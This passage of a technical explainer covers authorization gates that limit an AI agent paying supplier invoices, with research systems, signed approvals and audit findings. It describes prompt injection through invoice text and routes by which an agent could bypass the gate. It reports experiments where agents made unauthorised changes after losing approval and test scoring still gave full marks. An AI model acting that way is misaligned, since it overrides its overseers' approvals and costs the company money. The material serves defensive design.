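Checking arguments stopped nearly as many attacks and let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks. The agent still failed about a quarter of the tasks it could complete without a gate.

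The recipient is the most important argument in a payment, and *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that specifically protects it. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request, and others as untrusted, such as free text in a document. AgentCap records which values each source contained. If a transaction record includes an instruction to pay an attacker, the attacker's account appears only in an untrusted source, and AgentCap blocks the payment. If the user named the same recipient, the payment can go ahead. The agent must also state a purpose, such as paying a bill, but AgentCap does not treat this as evidence of good intent because the model writes it.

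Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report that, on two sets of attacks, AgentCap reduced the number that succeeded against both models they tested, and to zero for the newer model, GPT-5.4. They ran each test once, so the results may vary. The method has two weaknesses for supplier invoices. A genuine new supplier's account number may appear only on the invoice, as with the bill that NOMOS blocked. A value can also come from a trusted source but belong to the wrong payment, for example when the agent sends one known vendor's money to another.

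The invented company avoids both problems by not letting the agent supply an account number. The agent names an invoice, and the gate reads the vendor's account from the vendor file. A new vendor can't be paid until staff have added and confirmed its account.

### What LEANGUARD proves

A gate is itself a program, and a bug in it could allow a payment that the rules forbid. LEANGUARD's developers addressed this by proving that their program returns "allow" exactly when these conditions hold:

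```
At least one permission applies to the call, and
every requirement that applies is met, and
no prohibition applies, and
no rule produced an error.
```

The proof covers every possible history of earlier calls and applies to rules about order, such as "only after the agent has read this record". A proof checker verifies the proof once, when someone builds the policy, so this step adds no work to each payment. The last condition makes LEANGUARD stricter than Cedar, which skips a rule that produces an error.

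In tests on τ²-bench, five small models made at least 33 changes that the formal policy forbade. With LEANGUARD they made none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the agents received an explanation for each refusal, a difference that could be due to chance.

The proof guarantees correct payments only if every payment passes through the gate and the facts the gate uses are true. FORGE's guarantee depends on the same two conditions, and neither system can establish them for a company.

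### One unguarded route is enough

Saltzer and Schroeder called the first condition complete mediation. The invented company's gate sits in front of the agent's payment tool, but money can leave the company in other ways:

- through the bank's website, if the agent can use a browser in which a colleague is logged in;
- through a folder from which the banking software sends payment files every evening;
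- through the accounting system's own interface, if the agent can run code and read the file that holds its password.

Any one of these would let the agent release €50,000 without the gate evaluating a rule. This could happen even if no one is attacking the agent, since a model whose payment call fails may try another way to finish its task.

FORGE intercepts tool calls in the agent frameworks it supports and web requests sent through two common software libraries, but Palumbo and colleagues state that code that opens a network connection another way escapes the check. Jing's real sandbox also had a gap, since it prevented deletions outside the working folder on one disk but not on another.

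Controlling the credentials that make the routes work is more reliable than trying to list every route. If only the gate holds the bank's password or key, the bank will reject the agent's requests even if the agent finds another way to contact it. FORGE can add a credential to a web request after approving it, so the agent never sees the credential. AgentCap attaches a short-lived signed permission to each approved call, and a separate gateway rejects calls without one.

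The bank provides a second check because every payment reaches it, whichever route the agent took. If the bank allows this, the company can open a separate account for payments that the agent releases alone and set a limit of €20,000 a day, as in rule (d). If the gate failed, the company could then lose at most that amount a day from that account. The bank can't replace the gate because it can't tell whether a receipt exists. Each morning, the company also compares the bank statement with the gate's log to find payments without a logged decision, which have bypassed the gate.

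Even a gate that checks every action leaves the agent's written replies unchecked. In LEANGUARD's tests, attacks that worked through those replies succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel conversations with the gate, compared with 41.0% without it. An accounts payable agent blocked from releasing a payment can still email a supplier that the money is on its way.

### A payment allowed on the agent's word

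The second condition can fail even when every payment passes through the gate. Suppose the developer of the company's payment tool had included a field for the three-way match. A supplier sends an invoice for €1,900 for pump seals that never arrived, and the agent makes this call:

```
tool:            release_payment
invoice:         2026-0417
vendor:          V-1093
currency:        EUR
amountCents:     190000
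receiptMatched:  yes
```

The gate copies the "yes" into `documentsMatch` and requests a decision from Cedar. The payment now meets every condition in rule (a). If the totals are within the limits in rule (d), Cedar allows the payment and the €1,900 leaves the account, although the warehouse has no record of a delivery.

Rule (a) is correct here, and so are its tests and the solver's proof, but none of them covers where the value of `documentsMatch` came from. The agent may have read "goods received in full" on the supplier's invoice, confused this order with another, or found no receipt and gone ahead anyway, as the models in Zhao and Lin's experiment sometimes did.

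The corrected tool accepts much less:

```
tool:     release_payment
invoice:  2026-0417
```

The gate now looks up everything else. It finds no receipt, sets `documentsMatch` to false and refers the payment to the accounts payable manager. It also builds the bank transfer from the records it has just checked, so the agent cannot have one amount checked and another paid.

### A source for every fact

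The company then traces each fact in its rules to a record that the agent can read but not change.

| Fact | Where the gate reads it | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and currency | Invoice register | A clerk, or a program that imports electronic invoices |
| Payee's account | Vendor file | Staff, after a second employee has confirmed the account |
| Vendor's approval | Vendor file | Purchasing department |
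| Order | Purchasing system | Buyers |
| Receipt | Warehouse system | Storekeepers |
| Approver's role | Staff directory | The administrator who records appointments |
| Requester | Log of who started each agent, and for which task | The system that runs the agents |
| Changes of bank details | Change log | The vendor file's software, automatically |
| Totals under rule (d) | Payment record | The gate |

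The amount is the most awkward entry. It comes from the supplier, and many companies would like an agent to copy it from the invoice into the register, but the agent would then be writing a fact that decides whether it may pay. At the invented company, a clerk copies the amount from paper invoices. A company that wants the agent to do this can have the gate compare the copied amount with the order and the receipt, which would catch a misplaced decimal point but not a price that was already wrong in the order.

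The restriction that stops the agent from changing the facts the check trusts also needs a test. An engineer logs in with the agent's credentials and tries to change a receipt, a role and a vendor's account through every available tool, including general ones such as a database query or a spreadsheet import. All the attempts should fail. The engineer repeats the test for any helper agents, since a helper that can record receipts would give the agent an indirect way to change those facts.

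The facts must also be current. A gate that reads last night's copy of the vendor file will miss an account that changed this morning. LEANGUARD takes a fresh snapshot of the records for each decision and gives it a revision number, which ties the decision to one state of the data.

Records can also go missing. When two programs wrote to the log in Jing's system at the same time, 9.7% of entries disappeared, and with eight programs 31.3% did. A lock prevented any loss but made each write about four and a half times slower. If the invented company's payment record lost entries like this, the totals under rule (d) would be too low and the agent could spend more than its limit.

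### Failing closed when a supplier is due today

Sometimes the gate can't obtain a fact. For example, the warehouse system might stop responding at 15:00 on a Friday, when a €1,600 invoice from an approved vendor is due that day and the bank accepts transfers until 16:00. A gate that fails open would pay without confirming that the goods arrived, while one that fails closed would block the payment because the receipt is missing.

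The company's gate fails closed during the outage, but the payment can still be made. Without a confirmed receipt, rule (a) no longer allows the agent to release it alone. Rule (b) doesn't depend on the receipt, so the gate sends the payment to the accounts payable manager for approval. She can phone the storekeeper, which takes a few minutes.

An outage of the log of bank-detail changes is more serious. Rule (c) then blocks every approver, because the gate can't check whether they changed the account. If the gate itself stops working, no payments go out. Suppose the contract charges a late fee of 1%, or €16 on a €1,600 invoice. Letting payments through unchecked (failing open) would save €16 on each genuine invoice and lose €1,600 on each bad one, so it would save money overall only if fewer than about one in 100 of the unchecked invoices were bad. The usual share may well be lower, but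 a fraudster who can cause an outage, or learns of one, will send an invoice then.

Paying some bills late can do more harm than the late fee reflects, for example when the supplier would stop delivering heating fuel. The company therefore keeps an emergency route. Two directors release the payment on the bank's website, each under their own login, and enter the reason in the payment record. The agent has no access to either login. Because this route bypasses the gate, an accountant who approved none of the payments reviews every use of it the next working day.

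A gate can also fail open by accident. Suppose the change log is down and the code returns an empty list after a database error. Under rule (c), an empty list means that nobody changed the account, so every signature counts. A similar error can occur in Datalog. In the FORGE example, a lost approval record leads to a refusal, which is safe, but a condition such as `not BankChanged(v)` would hold whenever the record of the change was missing. LEANGUARD distinguishes "false" from "could not tell" and refuses in the second case.

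Failing closed can also hide faults. A bug in Jing's system made two kinds of request fail every time, and the software turned each failure into a refusal, which made the system look stricter. The company therefore logs "refused by rule" and "could not decide" separately, and the system alerts the engineer whenever it could not decide.

Far fewer harmless tasks get completed if nobody has set up the permissions they need. LEANGUARD was tested on simulated business applications without any permission to change data. The success rate of attacks through the user's own instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom application, whose harmless tasks rarely needed to change data, completion stayed at about 75%.

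Agents waste fewer calls when refusals come with an explanation. When LEANGUARD named the failed rule and added a hint, the five models made 719 blocked calls instead of 983, and 48 refused actions later succeeded properly, compared with 34. Sigdel and Baral also attach a "fix hint" to each refusal. For the pump seals, the hint could be that order 4711 has no receipt, so the agent can ask the storekeeper about the delivery. This hint is safe only because the agent cannot record the receipt itself.

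The gate also shouldn't treat every refusal as a sign of an attack. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default and drops by 30% after a refusal, to 0.56. Its example policy for a bank account requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. At the default recovery rate, an agent would need 79 normal actions to regain that score, so one refusal over a missing receipt could block its payments for days.

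To avoid much of the trouble on the due date, the invented company runs the rules once when an invoice arrives and again three days before it is due, without releasing any payment. These early runs reveal a missing receipt or an unavailable approver while there is still time to fix the problem. The gate repeats the full check when the payment goes out, because the vendor's account or the running totals may have changed since.

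## Tying human approval to the exact payment

Running the rules again at payment time catches changed facts only if the gate has a record of what the approver agreed to. So far, the gate passes Cedar a list of the roles that have approved. If the record behind that list contains only "finance director: yes" and an invoice number, the approval would also cover a different amount or bank account that someone entered later. The invented company therefore uses bound approvals, each of which is valid for one exact payment, can be used only once and expires.

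### From request to record

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, set out such a process for payments by people and by agents. They are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the system, and their paper describes a design without test results. Adapted to the invented company, a €30,000 invoice goes through six steps:

1. **Request.** The agent may not release €30,000 alone, so the gate builds a payment record from the company's own data and sends it to the finance director.
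2. **Display.** She sees the vendor, account, amount and invoice, the reason why the payment needs her, and any recent change of bank details. The page takes all of this from the payment record and not from the agent's summary.
3. **Decision.** She confirms her identity again and approves or rejects the payment.
4. **Credential.** The approval service signs a statement that she approved this record.
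5. **Recheck at release.** The gate rebuilds the record from current data, compares it with the approved one and runs the rules again. If everything passes, it marks the approval as used and sends the transfer.
6. **Record.** The company stores what she saw, what she decided, the results of the checks and the bank's answer. Later events, such as a returned transfer, become new entries and never overwrite old ones.

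In Blackburn and colleagues' design, an approval has no effect if the approver lacks authority over the payment. A valid approval does not raise the agent's own limit, so the next €30,000 invoice needs a new approval.

### The fields and their digest

| Field | Value in the example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payee account | Full account number, ending in 4471 | The money goes to an account the director never saw |
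| Amount | 3000000 cents | Her approval of €30,000 releases €90,000 |
| Currency | EUR | Approval of 30,000 yen releases €30,000 |
| Invoice | 2026-0611 | Her approval pays another invoice for the same sum |
| Rule version | Current versions of rules (b) and (c) | The approval survives a cut in her limit |
| Expiry | 16:00 today | The payment goes out next month, during a dispute with the vendor |
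| Single-use number | A random number that the gate never issues again | The agent pays the invoice twice |

The gate can compare a single value, called a digest, instead of comparing these fields one by one. A hash function such as SHA-256 computes the digest by turning text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same digest, and changing a single digit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest.

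```
digest = SHA-256(payee account | amount | currency | invoice |
                 rule version | expiry | single-use number)
```

The approval page and the gate must write the fields in exactly the same way. If one writes "30000.00" and the other "30,000", the digests differ and the gate refuses a genuine payment. The fields also need separators, because without them amount 300 with invoice 0611 and amount 3000 with invoice 611 would both become "3000611". Blackburn and colleagues include field names, decimals, time formats and empty values among the details to settle in advance. They suggest RFC 8785, a standard way of writing structured data, which the shopping protocol UCP also requires.

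A digest can show that something changed but not what, so the company stores the payment fields with it. Anyone can compute a digest, including an agent that has altered the payment. The approval service therefore signs the digest with a key the agent cannot reach.

### An account that changes at 10:20

Suppose the finance director approves the €30,000 payment at 10:00. At 10:20 a clerk replaces the vendor's account in the vendor file, and at 10:30 the agent tries to release the payment.

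| Check at 10:30 | Approved at 10:00 | Found at 10:30 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and limit | Finance director, up to €100,000 | Unchanged | Pass |
| Rule (c) | Neither requested the payment nor changed the account | The clerk changed the account | Pass |
| Amount, currency and invoice | €30,000, invoice 2026-0611 | Unchanged | Pass |
| Rule version | Current | Unchanged | Pass |
| Expiry and single use | Valid until 16:00, unused | Still valid, unused | Pass |
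| Payee account | Ends in 4471 | Ends in 9038 | Fail |
| Digest | Covers 4471 | Covers 9038 | Fail: refused |

If the approval covered only the invoice and the amount, all the remaining checks would pass and €30,000 would go to the new account, with the finance director recorded as the approver.

The gate doesn't pay the old account either, because the vendor may really have changed banks and closed it. The gate can't distinguish a genuine change from a fraudulent one, so it creates a new request that shows both accounts, the time of the change and the clerk's name. If the finance director had made the change herself, rule (c) would bar her from approving the new request, and the payment would wait for her substitute's approval.

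### Two approvers, one digest

Payments above €100,000 need approval from both the finance director and the chief financial officer. Suppose the finance director approves €150,000 to account A, the account changes to B, and the chief financial officer approves the payment to B. The company now has signatures from two different people in the required roles, which satisfies rule (b) as written, even though only one of them has approved account B.

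Both must therefore sign the same digest, as Blackburn and colleagues also require. The gate counts a signature towards `approvedAs` and `signerCount` only if it covers the digest that the gate computes at release. The Cedar rule doesn't change. In the example, the gate counts only the chief financial officer's signature, so the payment waits.

The gate has to create the expiry time and the single-use number once and send the same values to both approvers, because the digests would never match if each request had its own number. Each approver's name and signing time belong in the signature, outside the digest.

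If a manager approves a payment run as "40 invoices, €61,300 in total", someone could swap one invoice for another of the same amount without changing either figure. Blackburn and colleagues therefore accept a batch approval only if it covers each individual payment. The manager can still approve the run with one click if her signature covers a list of 40 digests, one for each payment.

### Authority at the moment of payment

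Software agents already have approval problems like these. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, which are vendors' notices of flaws they have fixed, for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the software did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. One product displayed a command without some of its arguments and then ran it with them. Another sent an approved file transfer to a different machine. In the other five, something changed after the approval, but the software still relied on it. For example, a user approved a script and the agent ran a rewritten version. The company's 10:20 case belongs with these five.

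The 17 advisories show that asking a person for approval is not enough. They don't show how common such flaws are, because Santos-Grueiro selected them by fixed criteria that suit the question, and 13 of them concern OpenClaw.

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to require that at least one complete justification be valid at the last point where the system can still withhold the action.

| Part of the justification | Meaning for a supplier payment |
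|---|---|
| Grant | An approval that nobody has withdrawn, covering this exact payment |
| Premises | Facts the approver relied on, such as the vendor's account, are still current |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps, such as the second signature, are complete |
| Binding | The transfer about to go out matches the approved one |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the payment run or the agent's task |

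All the parts must come from the same justification:

```
Right:  there is one approval whose every part is valid now.
Wrong:  for every part, there is some approval in which
        that part is valid now.
```

Suppose the finance director approves a payment to account A, and the account then changes to B. Her deputy approves the payment to B, becomes suspicious and withdraws the approval. The director's approval of A is still on file. If the gate checks separately for a live approval and for an approval that names the current account, the director's approval passes the first check and the deputy's withdrawn approval passes the second. The gate then pays B, which nobody now approves. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by making each part carry the identifier of its approval. A signed digest has the same effect here because it covers the account and the other fields as one unit.

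This combination of approvals appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the advisories. The condition also helps the payer. If the deputy had not withdrawn, the deputy's approval would be enough by itself, and the director's outdated one would do no harm.

### Why a check just before payment can fail

If a clerk changes the account after the gate checks it but before the gate builds the transfer, the money goes to an account the gate never compared with the approval. The check and the action therefore have to form one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro tested this with a ticket system whose approvals came from a separate service. Rechecking both services just before the change caught a withdrawn approval in all 15 runs where the withdrawal came before the recheck, but the unauthorised change went through in all 15 runs where the withdrawal came between the recheck and the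 change.

If approvals and payments sit in different systems, one lock can't cover both. Santos-Grueiro's approval service then issues a short-lived, single-use permission for the exact action, and the payment system uses it up in the same step as the payment. If someone withdraws the approval after the service issues the permission, the payment can still go ahead until the permission expires. With a ten-second permission, that risk lasts ten seconds, plus any difference between the two systems' clocks.

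Santos-Grueiro's COMMITGATE was only slightly slower than a simpler program that applied the same policy. It added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the first check on average, and less than a millisecond to a complete process of 47 to 57 milliseconds. Because both programs run checks, these figures don't show how much delay checking adds compared with no checking.

Tying an approval to too many facts causes needless refusals. In one test, 16 requests tried to change the same record at once, each tied to the record's current version. The first to succeed created a new version, so the other 15 failed. The invented company would have this problem if it tied approvals to the version of the whole vendor record and the system updated that record after every payment. The company therefore ties approvals to the account number. The rule version likewise covers only rules (b) and (c), so an edit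 to an unrelated rule doesn't cancel every waiting approval.

Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that a mathematical model of the method is safe, but did not prove this for the programs used in the tests. Like FORGE's and LEANGUARD's guarantees, this one assumes that every action goes through the check and that the facts are true. It also assumes that the policy lists every fact that matters, that no service reuses an approval's identifier, and that the check and the action happen as one step.

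The last assumption needs adapting for a bank transfer, because the company can't update its own database and the bank's in one step. The gate can lock the account number, check the digest, mark the approval as used and write the finished payment order in one step, then send exactly that order. If the vendor's account changes a second later, the company has to ask the bank to recall the money. If the bank doesn't respond to the order, the gate can resend it without a new approval.

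### What agents did after losing approval

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice that they have lost permission. Five models carried out 18 tasks under instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. During each task, someone withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received either no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change.

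| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The totals for Fable are lower because Anthropic's service refused to answer in the other runs. Some failures in the "no signal" column were unavoidable because the agent had no way to discover that the approval had been withdrawn. But even when the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools, every model still went ahead in more than half the cases.

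The status tool helped only the agents that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did in 12. Qwen never checked, and 12 of its 15 failures in the "notice" column happened because it sent the change before the notice could arrive. Even a careful agent can lose its approval just after its last check, so notices can't replace the gate.

A test that checks only the final result can miss an agent acting without approval. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the approval disappeared just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models made the forbidden change every time, and the official scoring gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

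Agents can also cope well with a refusal if they have a permitted alternative. In a software task, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish a bug fix after losing approval for the live version. All 12 attempts succeeded when the system did not check the approval. When it did, none succeeded, and in 11 of 12 cases the agent instead published to a separately approved test area, as its instructions suggested. A payment agent's instructions could similarly include requesting a new approval if a digest does not match.

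The approval functions built into agent software don't necessarily provide this protection. According to Santos-Grueiro, neither LangChain's approval component nor the OpenHands toolkit rereads the approval policy or outside records when an approved tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties each decision to a fingerprint of the call's arguments, which would catch a changed argument. But the invented company's agent sends only an invoice number, which stays the same when the vendor's account changes, so the company's gate has to check whether the account has changed since approval.

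### Signed mandates in AP2 and the card networks

Payment companies are developing their own signed approvals, mainly for agents that shop for consumers. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which describes the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), calls these approvals mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for that basket.

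In AP2, if the user is present, they see and approve the final purchase on a screen that no language model controls. Otherwise, the user approves limits in advance, such as a maximum price and a list of merchants. The agent later signs a mandate for the exact purchase with its own key, and the recipients check that the purchase fits the limits. The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve one.

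AP2's *Payment Mandate* has much in common with the company's bound approval, but several fields are missing.

| Company's approval | AP2 payment mandate |
|---|---|
| Payee account | The example gives the merchant's identifier, name and website |
| Amount and currency | Included |
| Invoice | Digest of the checkout that the merchant signed |
| Rule version | None; the version number refers to the mandate's format |
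| Approver's role | None |
| Expiry | Optional |
| Single use | Ties the final mandate to one checkout |

The specification also contains a unit error. It defines purchase limits as whole numbers of cents, but one example sets a maximum of 100.50. Software that followed the definition when checking a payment might reject this limit or read it as about one dollar.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent hidden instructions from misleading an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. But AP2's protection against double spending depends partly on the agent, which must not sign a second purchase under the same limits until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but the text doesn't require them to, so a company that uses AP2 should keep its own totals.

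Mastercard's scheme works in a similar way. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft, links up to three signed layers:

| Layer | What it establishes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider to user | The user's identity and signing key | About a year |
| User to agent | A final purchase, or limits for a later one | About 15 minutes for a purchase; 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
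| Agent to network and merchant | The purchase the agent chose within those limits | About 5 minutes |

Software can enforce the limits on amount, payee and merchant. Descriptions such as colour and size are only informational, so the chain would not reliably stop an agent from buying the wrong pump at a permitted price.

Visa's protocol mainly concerns the agent's identity. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a merchant checks the signature on an agent's request. A valid signature shows that a Visa-approved agent sent the request and that nobody has altered it. Electronic Payments International reports that the request can also carry the agent's intent and payment information. None of this proves that the buyer's employer allowed the purchase.

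A mandate proves that the holder of a certain key approved certain terms. If an employee uses a company card to approve a €26,000 pump, the mandate can be valid even though the company's authority matrix requires the finance director's approval. A mandate also doesn't show that the goods arrived, that someone other than the approver requested the purchase, or that the agent has stayed within its daily limit. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, mandates don't establish whether outside conditions, such as sufficient funds, hold when the payment runs. The company therefore has to check the payment against its own rules before anyone signs.

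The question may not arise yet for ordinary supplier invoices, because the first version of AP2 supports payments such as credit and debit cards, and bank transfers are only on its roadmap.

### Whether approvers really check

A digest proves that the finance director approved a particular account number, but not that she looked at it. People who handle many similar requests may start approving them without reading (approval fatigue). They may also accept a machine's recommendation even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it (automation bias).

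None of the protocols above comes with measurements of how carefully people review requests, and Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests used a script as the approver. These sources are therefore much stronger evidence that an approval can be technically tied to an exact payment than that people judge payments well before approving them.

A company can measure how well an approver catches wrong requests by mixing in test requests that it knows to be wrong. It learns less from the approval rate. If two in every 100 requests are wrong, a perfect approver accepts 98% and someone who never reads them accepts 100%, a difference that is easy to miss in a monthly report.

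Sometimes approvers cannot find the error however carefully they read, as when a product displayed a command with part of it hidden. Approvers can also share the requester's mistake, as the hospital managers in St. Louis did with split purchases.

### Reviewer load at two thresholds

Suppose that 240 of the invented company's 600 monthly invoices are for up to €500, 210 are for between €500 and €2,000, 148 are for between €2,000 and €100,000, and two are for more than €100,000. The two largest need two reviews each. Of the 450 invoices up to €2,000, 40 need a person anyway because the documents don't match or the agent has reached a limit. Sixteen of those 40 are for €500 or less.

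| | Agent's limit is €2,000 | Agent's limit is €500 | A person approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews a month | 192 | 378 | 602 |
| Hours, at five minutes per review | 16 | 31.5 | about 50 |
| Minutes per review, if approvers have only 16 hours | 5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Lowering the limit to €500 adds 186 reviews a month, or 15.5 hours. At €40 an hour, that costs €7,440 a year. If a careful review stops 80% of bad invoices in this range and such invoices average €1,200, reviewing a bad invoice saves €960 on average. The extra reviews save more than they cost if at least eight of the 2,232 additional invoices reviewed each year are bad.

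The company might instead expect the same people to do twice as many reviews in the same 16 hours. Suppose this reduces the share of bad payments they stop from 80% to 60%. If one bad €30,000 payment a year reaches them, the expected loss on it rises from €6,000 to €12,000. Each bad €1,200 invoice they now review saves an expected €720, so they would need to see nine a year to offset the extra €6,000. The 80% and 60% are assumptions, but the calculation shows how a stricter threshold can increase losses if reviewers get no extra time.

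Having a person approve every payment catches small frauds that stay below any threshold, including those of a patient fraudster who keeps within rule (d). It also protects a company that doesn't yet know how often its gate makes mistakes. A firm with 30 invoices a month could review them all in two and a half hours and would gain little from letting an agent pay without approval.

With 600 invoices, the invented company prefers to ask for fewer approvals and prepare each request better. Each request lists anything unusual first, such as a new account, a first payment to the vendor or earlier invoices that suggest a split purchase. The approver sees the agent's recommendation only after opening the invoice. If the account has changed, she also has to enter its last four digits from the note of the confirming phone call, which takes a few seconds and is hard to do without looking at the note.

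The company keeps the €2,000 limit, but each month an accountant reviews a random 20 of the roughly 410 payments the agent makes alone. This takes less than two hours. If a fraudster gets three false invoices through every month, the sample has about a 14% chance of including at least one in any month and about an 84% chance over a year. The accountant still has to recognise the invoice as false, and the money has already gone by the time of the review.

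## Keeping the rules correct as the organisation changes

The invented company's rules refer to roles, limits, currencies and records, all of which change. A rule that was correct in March can release a forbidden payment in October even if nobody has edited it, for example because the person who held a role has left. The company therefore lists the events that affect its rules and decides who must report each one.

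### Events that make a correct rule wrong

| Event | Who tells whom | What has to change | How a missed update shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised limit | Finance director tells the engineer who writes the rules | Rule (b) and the limits in the accounting system and at the bank | After a cut, the old approver still releases payments; after a rise, payments wait for someone more senior |
| Leaver | Human resources tells the administrator of the staff directory before the last day | Role, login, bank mandate and the accountable person for each agent | Approvals or logins date from after the last day |
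| Promotion or transfer | Human resources tells the same administrator | The old role ends when the new one starts | One person holds the roles of both jobs |
| Reorganisation | Human resources tells the finance director | Reporting lines, budget owners and accountable persons | Requests go to a manager who no longer runs the department |
| New subsidiary or currency | Finance director tells purchasing and the engineer | Vendor groups, running totals and exchange rates | A shared vendor gets two allowances; the gate refuses invoices it cannot convert |
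| New agent tool | Developer tells the finance director and the engineer before connecting it | List of actions and a rule for the tool | Default deny blocks the tool or, if it bypasses the gate, the bank statement shows payments without a decision |
| Accounting-system update | IT department tells the engineer | Field names, units and status codes | "Could not decide" entries jump overnight, or the agent suddenly releases many more payments alone |

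### Leavers and leftover access

Australian government bodies are supposed to remove a leaver's access the same day. The Australian National Audit Office's *Management of ICT System Access* reports that eight of 18 large bodies did not do this adequately in 2020–21, and that in five of the eight someone used an account after its owner no longer needed it. The main cause was late notice of departures. Human resources, IT and the leaver's team were often unsure which of them had to act. In a later audit of the defence department, 1,451 users had kept their access too long, and former staff and contractors had logged in almost 2,000 times.

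The City of College Station's *Audit of Segregation of Duties within ERP Role-Based Access* (2024) found the same problem in the Texas city's accounting system. The IT department could usually close an account within one business day of hearing that someone had left, but accounts stayed open for 32 days on average because departments sent the notice late.

Agents make this worse, since closing a person's login doesn't stop an agent that has its own credentials. If the senior clerk who is accountable for the payables agent leaves, the agent keeps requesting payments. The company's gate therefore checks whether the accountable person still works there. If they don't, it refuses the payments until the company names a successor.

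Linking the staff directory to the personnel records removes one manual step. Australia's health department introduced a system that ends access on the leaving date, but a manager still has to enter the request. Such improvements can also be temporary. In 2021–22, some leavers from the Attorney-General's Department kept their access for up to 13 days, and the department tightened its controls the following year. The Australian National Audit Office's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* (2026) found that the department was again failing to remove leavers' access promptly, and that some had used the finance system after leaving. The invented company therefore also searches its logs daily for approvals, logins and tool calls by people who have left. In 2022–23, 78% of Australian government bodies had no control for detecting such use, according to the audit office.

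### Roles that accumulate

Employees who change jobs within an organisation can keep permissions from their old ones. College Station had not audited users' privileges since installing its accounting system in 2015. IT gave new employees the same roles as a predecessor or a colleague in a similar job, including any permissions that person should no longer have had. Auditors found at least one conflict between duties for 128 users, in a system with 470 active accounts. Of the 258 roles in use, 44 contained a conflict on their own, so even a new employee with a single role could receive incompatible permissions. Some finance staff could change a vendor's bank details and approve the change themselves.

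Austin Transit Partnership's *User Roles in Key Systems Audit Report* (2025) counted 569 roles among 60 employees, an average of more than nine each. Some employees could both set up a vendor and pay it. Adding organisations to a system can cause similar problems. iStart's *Audit Office report highlights ERP pain points* describes a shared accounting system in New South Wales that took on many agencies at once, which led to excessive access and weak separation of duties. IDM's *IT Governance Lacking in NSW Public Sector* reports that four of the state's agencies had granted access without proper approval.

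These audits count what people could have done with their access, and a conflict between roles may be harmless if another setting blocks it. All of the audits concern public bodies, so they give no error rate for private companies. They do show that a gate can apply a correct rule to wrong role data. At the invented company, a transfer ends all of an employee's old roles before the new ones begin, and nobody sets up an employee's access by copying a colleague's roles.

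College Station's system could also give a former employee's user ID to someone else after 12 weeks. Rule (c) looks back 90 days, which is six days longer, so a new employee with a recycled ID could be barred from approving a payment because of a bank change the previous holder made. The company therefore never reuses an ID.

PayPal's gateway for language models avoids some of this upkeep during reorganisations. As Sasidharan and colleagues describe, its rules name the leader of an organisation instead of listing teams, and the gateway looks up who reports to that leader. When a team moves, its access and budgets move with it. This depends on an accurate directory, because one wrong reporting line can give a whole team the wrong budget.

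### A lower limit from the 15th

Suppose the company lowers the accounts payable manager's limit from €25,000 to €15,000 from 15 October 2026. The obvious edit is to replace 2500000 with 1500000 in rule (b). But the same line lets the chief financial officer approve up to €25,000, which the company added so that payments could go ahead when the finance director is away. The edit would cut both limits. Version 4 of the rule therefore splits the band in two:

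```
// Rule (b), version 4: in force from 15 October 2026.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payables",
  action == Action::"releaseApproved",
  resource is Payment
)
when {
  context has ruleTime &&
  context.ruleTime >= datetime("2026-10-15T00:00:00+0200") &&
  resource.currency == "EUR" &&
  resource.amountCents > 0 &&
  (
    // up to 15,000: any of three roles
    (resource.amountCents <= 1500000 &&
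     context.approvedAs.containsAny(
       ["ap-manager", "finance-director", "cfo"])) ||
    // up to 25,000: no longer the manager
    (resource.amountCents <= 2500000 &&
     context.approvedAs.containsAny(["finance-director", "cfo"])) ||
    // the rest is unchanged
    (resource.amountCents <= 10000000 &&
     context.approvedAs.contains("finance-director")) ||
    (context.approvedAs.containsAll(["finance-director", "cfo"]) &&
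     context.signerCount >= 2)
  )
};
```

The opposite condition, `context.ruleTime < datetime("2026-10-15T00:00:00+0200")`, ends version 3. Without it, both versions would apply from the 15th. One matching permit is enough to allow a request in Cedar, so the old version would still let the manager approve €20,000 despite the lower limit.

The gate fills in `ruleTime`, but the written policy must specify which time to use. Suppose the agent requests a €20,000 payment on Wednesday the 14th. The manager approves it that afternoon, and her approval is valid until the due date, Friday the 16th. On Friday the gate is ready to release the money.

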